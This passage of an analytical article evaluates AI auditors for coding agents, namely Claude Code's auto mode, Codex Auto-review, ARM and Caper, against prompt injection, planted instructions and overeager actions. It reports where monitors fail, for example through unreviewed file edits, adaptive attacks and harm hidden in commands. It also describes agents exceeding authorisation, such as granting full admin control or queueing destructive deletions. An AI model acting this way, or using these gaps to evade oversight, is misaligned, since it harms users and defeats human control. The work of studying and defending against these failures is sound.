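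For call C, an override is safe only if the programmer has checked the package against a source other than the issue and the agent's account of it. Otherwise, the stranger's explanation can influence the programmer's decision to override the auditor.

### What a denial reveals

A denied call returns no data, but the denial can still reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows planted instructions and tries to read an employee's salary record. The policy engine denies the call, but the agent can infer that the record exists and is protected. If the agent later mentions this in an email, it leaks a fact about the record without having read it. Ordinary labels miss the leak because no labelled data reached the agent. A series of denials could reveal much more, such as which files a company protects.

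A written reason can reveal far more to the agent than a bare denial. A developer could limit the agent to a few fixed reasons, such as "recipient not authorised" or "needs the user's confirmation", and show the full explanation only to the user. With eight possible reasons, each denial would give the agent at most three bits of information. The reason would still help an honest agent correct its call.

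As a remedy, Chinaei proposes ARM, a system that records each denied call in the same graph that tracks data provenance and links it to the agent's next call. ARM then blocks any call linked to a denial in this way. It stopped the attacks in all three constructed scenarios, one of which involved a leak through a denial, while a simpler provenance check stopped none. ARM's checks took less than a millisecond.

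The scenarios were designed to show what the graph adds, so they don't indicate how often ARM would stop real attacks or block harmless work. False denials could be common, because ARM can't determine whether a denial influenced the next call and treats it as if it did. As described, the rule would also block the safer alternative that Claude Code and Codex agents are instructed to look for. To let the agent try that alternative, a developer could apply the rule only to calls that send information out. After a denial, the agent could then still edit files and run tests but would need approval to send an email.

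## How well auditors perform in tests and in use

In everyday use, an auditor denies very few calls. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues published in April 2026, Codex sent 720 to its reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In manual mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted the user. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative because the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox settings, but estimates that Codex generally stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode.

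These numbers are better evidence of convenience than of safety. OpenAI doesn't report whether any of the 713 approved actions did harm, and an auditor that approved everything would never have interrupted anyone. To measure how often an auditor misses harmful calls, testers need calls they know are harmful. Real sessions contain few, so most published tests use invented ones.

### OpenAI's tests of Auto-review

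OpenAI ran the following tests on its own product. It gives no sample sizes, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the percentages.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved, March 2026 | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three categories | 99.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | 90.2% denied |
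| MonitoringBench (hard version), a benchmark for models that monitor agents | At least one action denied in 96.1% of runs |

The 99.1% approval rate implies that Auto-review denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. Most of those denials were probably mistakes, but some may have blocked harmful calls that a user approved without much thought. The sample also comes from ordinary work at OpenAI, so the test doesn't show how many harmless calls Auto-review would deny after an agent has read hostile text, which may make those calls look more suspicious.

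OpenAI's main figure for prompt injection, 99.3%, covers attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files to an outside address. A footnote gives 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data, so the reviewer must have done much worse on the added categories. If those were the only two added and all five categories were the same size, it would have denied about 77% of the deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed such actions mostly because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. That may well be right, since deleting a temporary file does little harm. But it means the label "harmful" was doubtful for part of the test, and a reader can't tell how large that part was.

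For issue 41, call B is among the kinds of attack on which the reviewer scored 99.3%. A harmful version of call A, in which the agent damages the parser and pushes the result, would be closer to data tampering.

The MonitoringBench result uses a more lenient standard, because a single denial anywhere in a harmful run counts as a success. An auditor that denied 1% of calls at random would succeed on about 18% of harmful runs with 20 reviewed calls.

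### People and auto mode on the same commands

Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

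The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
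| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the two together would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is hardly better than auto mode alone. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. The commands that auto mode missed apparently tended to look harmless to people as well.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' low score, because even early in a session they blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands. Their rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. A developer working on a company's live database would presumably be more careful, although the study can't show how much more.

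The study also leaves out false denials, so the 89% has to be read alongside a false-denial rate measured separately on ordinary work, such as the 0.4% that Anthropic published in March. The vendor planted clearly dangerous commands, with no hostile text to justify them. Call C, where a plausible bug report names the package, would be a harder test for both sides.

### Approval habits and harm in real sessions

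In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because most calls are harmless and should be approved. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they can be critical when they pay attention. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring a different solution.

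According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. For those users, the alternative to an auditor is no review. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it described the classifier's 17% miss rate on real overeager actions as a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions, but "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

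Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions flagged by its safety systems, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

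This is the only published comparison based on damage in real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or have worked on different things. The safety systems may also flag different kinds of session in each mode. For instance, if a blocked attempt is enough to flag an auto mode session, many flagged sessions will involve no harm, and the harm rate among them will look low. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or any figure for sessions without permission checks.

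Anthropic describes two cases in which its classifier blocked potentially harmful actions. In one, someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, but the agent tried to grant full administrative control of the account. In the other, an agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Anthropic doesn't mention an attacker in either case, and a company is more likely to publish such successes than the calls its auditor missed.

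### Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot that tested the classifier in three ways. Apollo inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, ran fixed benchmarks such as MonitoringBench, and ran simulations in which it steered an agent towards harm with the monitor running. Apollo gives no miss rates. The published fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% comes from Anthropic, whose product was being tested.

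The pilot lasted two weeks. Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with suggestions for improvement, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo Research tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never received. On this second set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the original miss rate on that set was also 12%, the new one would be

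0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 ≈ 7.8%.

Anthropic's figure of 7% combines both sets of attacks, including the set it used to make the improvements, so the rate on new attacks may be slightly higher. But the classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, which is good evidence that the changes did more than patch particular cases. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger classifier also blocked more harmless calls.

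It warns against applying the 7% figure to real work, because Apollo Research designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Ordinary agents rarely attempt anything so malicious, so the rate of missed harm per session should be far below 7%. But an attacker who studies the classifier for longer than two weeks might do better than Apollo Research did.

The pilot also showed that it is hard to decide what counts as a miss. A monitor can block a risky change when the agent makes it, or wait until the agent runs or publishes the result. Early blocking stops many edits that would never have caused harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch the harmful ones. If an auditor lets the agent write a harmful edit to the parser and then blocks the push, that counts as a miss only if the auditor was supposed to block the edit itself.

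### The Trajectory Labs test of prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code and Codex. The test used 72 scenarios in which text was planted in data to make the agent do something irreversible, such as sending out private data or committing fraud. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times, using the product versions available on 17 July 2026.

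| Agent | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The result for Claude is weak evidence about the auditor, because the attacks almost never succeeded without one. If the average of 0.09% covers the same three models, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Even with an auditor that did nothing, there would then have been about a 13% chance of seeing no successful attacks. Auto mode also adds the probe that warns the agent about suspicious tool results, so even a clear improvement couldn't be attributed to the classifier alone. Anthropic recommends treating the results as a measurement of the underlying models, because the test used the same simple browser connection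 for every agent and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser products.

The Codex figures are better evidence of how much a reviewer contributes. They correspond to 137 successful attacks in 720 attempts with full access and 42 in 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review, a fall of 69%. But full access also removes the sandbox, so in the Auto-review runs the sandbox may have stopped some attacks without any decision by the reviewer. The 42 successes could come from as few as five scenarios, which makes the 5.83% quite uncertain. According to Anthropic, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before the results came out, which could change the figure.

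Zero successes don't establish a rate of zero. The usual upper limit is the rate r at which a run of n independent failures would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

With n = 720, r is about 0.4%. That calculation treats the ten runs of each scenario as independent. If an attack that fails once against a model nearly always fails again, the test has only 72 independent results, and the limit rises to about 4%. The correct limit is probably between the two, but Anthropic hasn't published the results by scenario needed to determine it.

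Both limits apply only to attacks drawn from the same pool. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which isn't among the models in the results, so every agent faced attacks tailored to a different model. A real attacker can tailor the text to the agent and auditor that a company uses, and repeated attempts make success much more likely. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts but in 5% to 6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a different kind of attack that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in most of a handful of runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Anthropic had not publicly addressed the finding when The Next Web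 published *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

### Ambiguous requests and unreviewed edits

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on tasks designed to be difficult. In spring 2026, Ji and colleagues ran Claude Code on AmPermBench's 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts and judged each of the 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

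Part of the cause is that some actions never reach the classifier. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allows without review. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. On tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files, auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions. Ji and colleagues write that auto mode relies on dangerous actions passing through the shell, and many of these actions didn't.

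The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It approved 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's much better figures, because the workloads are so different. Every prompt in AmPermBench is ambiguous, and the classifier misjudged consent in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. The benchmark doesn't show how common such requests are, and the test predates the changes that followed Apollo Research's attacks. Still, the results suggest that a short request such as "fix issue 41" is harder for the auditor than an average over all of a company's traffic would imply.

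### Harm that the command doesn't show

An auditor that reads only a command's text can also miss harm in the code that the command runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a project. In one project it deletes only the build files, but in another a configuration file makes it delete the source code too. The auditor can't tell from the text which case is dangerous, because the command is identical in both.

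Wu and colleagues, at Singapore Management University, built an approval system called Caper for such cases. It first runs each proposed command in a sealed copy of the agent's environment, without network access, while ordinary code records what happens. A model then receives the conversation, the command and a short report of the effects, such as which files changed and whether the command read a password file. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the environment and gives the agent a reason.

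The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode, on two benchmarks. SABER contains 682 coding tasks in which an agent can easily do harm. In 275 of them the danger comes from planted instructions, and in the rest it comes from the agent's own mistakes or a request that turns out to be dangerous. YoloFS-Ext, which the researchers built themselves, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless counterpart with the same request and command. The table gives percentages.

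| System | SABER: harm | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| Caper in the researchers' agent program | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

Auto mode had the lowest harm rate of the six existing systems on SABER, but it still allowed about three quarters as much harm as running the agent without approval, and the agent completed fewer tasks under auto mode. It reduced harm even less on tasks where the harm was hidden.

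The researchers ran the official Claude Code program with its own rules, but used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so these aren't results for the product that Anthropic's customers use. They ran each task only once. The runs without approval also appear to have used a different agent program, which may explain part of the gap between the first two rows. Comparing auto mode with Caper inside Claude Code is fairer, because both used the same program and the same two models. In that comparison, information about effects reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER.

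Another experiment on YoloFS-Ext separates the value of the information from the strictness of the auditor. Without the report of observed effects, Caper's approver held harm to 17.6%, but only by blocking 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it instead read the referenced files and predicted the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but it blocked the same share of twins because its predictions were uncertain. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and harm was 7.8%. A weaker approver gained less from the report. Its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

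The approver did best when it received only the command and the report, without the user's request or the conversation. Harm then fell to 1.0%, and the approver blocked none of the twins. This result probably depends on the benchmark, in which the hidden deletion is wrong whatever the user wanted. If the user might have authorised the deletion, an auditor has to know the request.

Caper's method could help with call C. The system would install the package in the sealed copy, with access to the package registry, and the trial would show the auditor whether the installation had read the file of secrets. A malicious package could still run harmlessly during the trial and do damage later. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper. The method also can't undo anything that leaves the copy, so it suits installations better than emails.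 A trial adds only about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one.

### The dispute over probabilistic protection

After Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, Willison accepted that it was better than asking people to approve actions one by one. But he pointed out that the 89% result left 11% of dangerous commands unblocked, and he wanted independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from running a malicious package that a project's instructions presented as normal setup. No published result isolates this case, which is essentially call C, so his doubt remains unresolved.

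In a 2025 talk, Willison argued that a defence which doesn't work every time is "not a useful security defense at all", and that only a sandbox is credible. He has repeated this advice since, most recently in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026), where he recommends restricting the agent's network access and keeping passwords out of its reach.

Some of Anthropic's staff have spoken as if the problem were nearly solved. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". A colleague joked that the August announcement should have claimed to defeat the "lethal trifecta", Willison's name for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The company's written statements are much more cautious. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes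 changes to live systems themselves. It also says that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss and that protection in the model "can't stand alone". Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. They add that it doesn't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

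Neither company claims a guarantee. The disagreement is about how much an imperfect auditor is worth, which depends on whether the harm comes from honest mistakes or attacks. Agents that make honest mistakes aren't trying to get past the auditor. If it catches 89% of these mistakes, it prevents about 89% of the damage, so its average miss rate is a sensible measure. An attacker, however, looks for cases the auditor misses and can reuse them. If an attack misleads 1,000 agents and gets a harmful call past the auditor 1% of the time, about ten of the calls will run. Willison worries most about attackers, whereas Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager actions and honest mistakes, so they are partly addressing different problems.

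A sandbox has its own weaknesses, because somebody has to decide what it allows. Anthropic describes a case in which planted instructions led its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, to send a user's files to an attacker's account. The sandbox worked as designed, but it had to permit the address the agent used. For issue 41, a sandbox could stop call B by denying the agent access to the secrets, but it can't determine whether the edit in call A repairs or damages the parser. A sandbox can still greatly reduce the number of calls that need a judgement. Adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%.

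An auditor that checks tool calls against the user's request can also miss attacks in which the request itself is harmful. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The exercise took place before auto mode's release, so it didn't test the classifier. But the harmful instruction came from the user's own account, so such an auditor would have found that the calls matched the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of reach.
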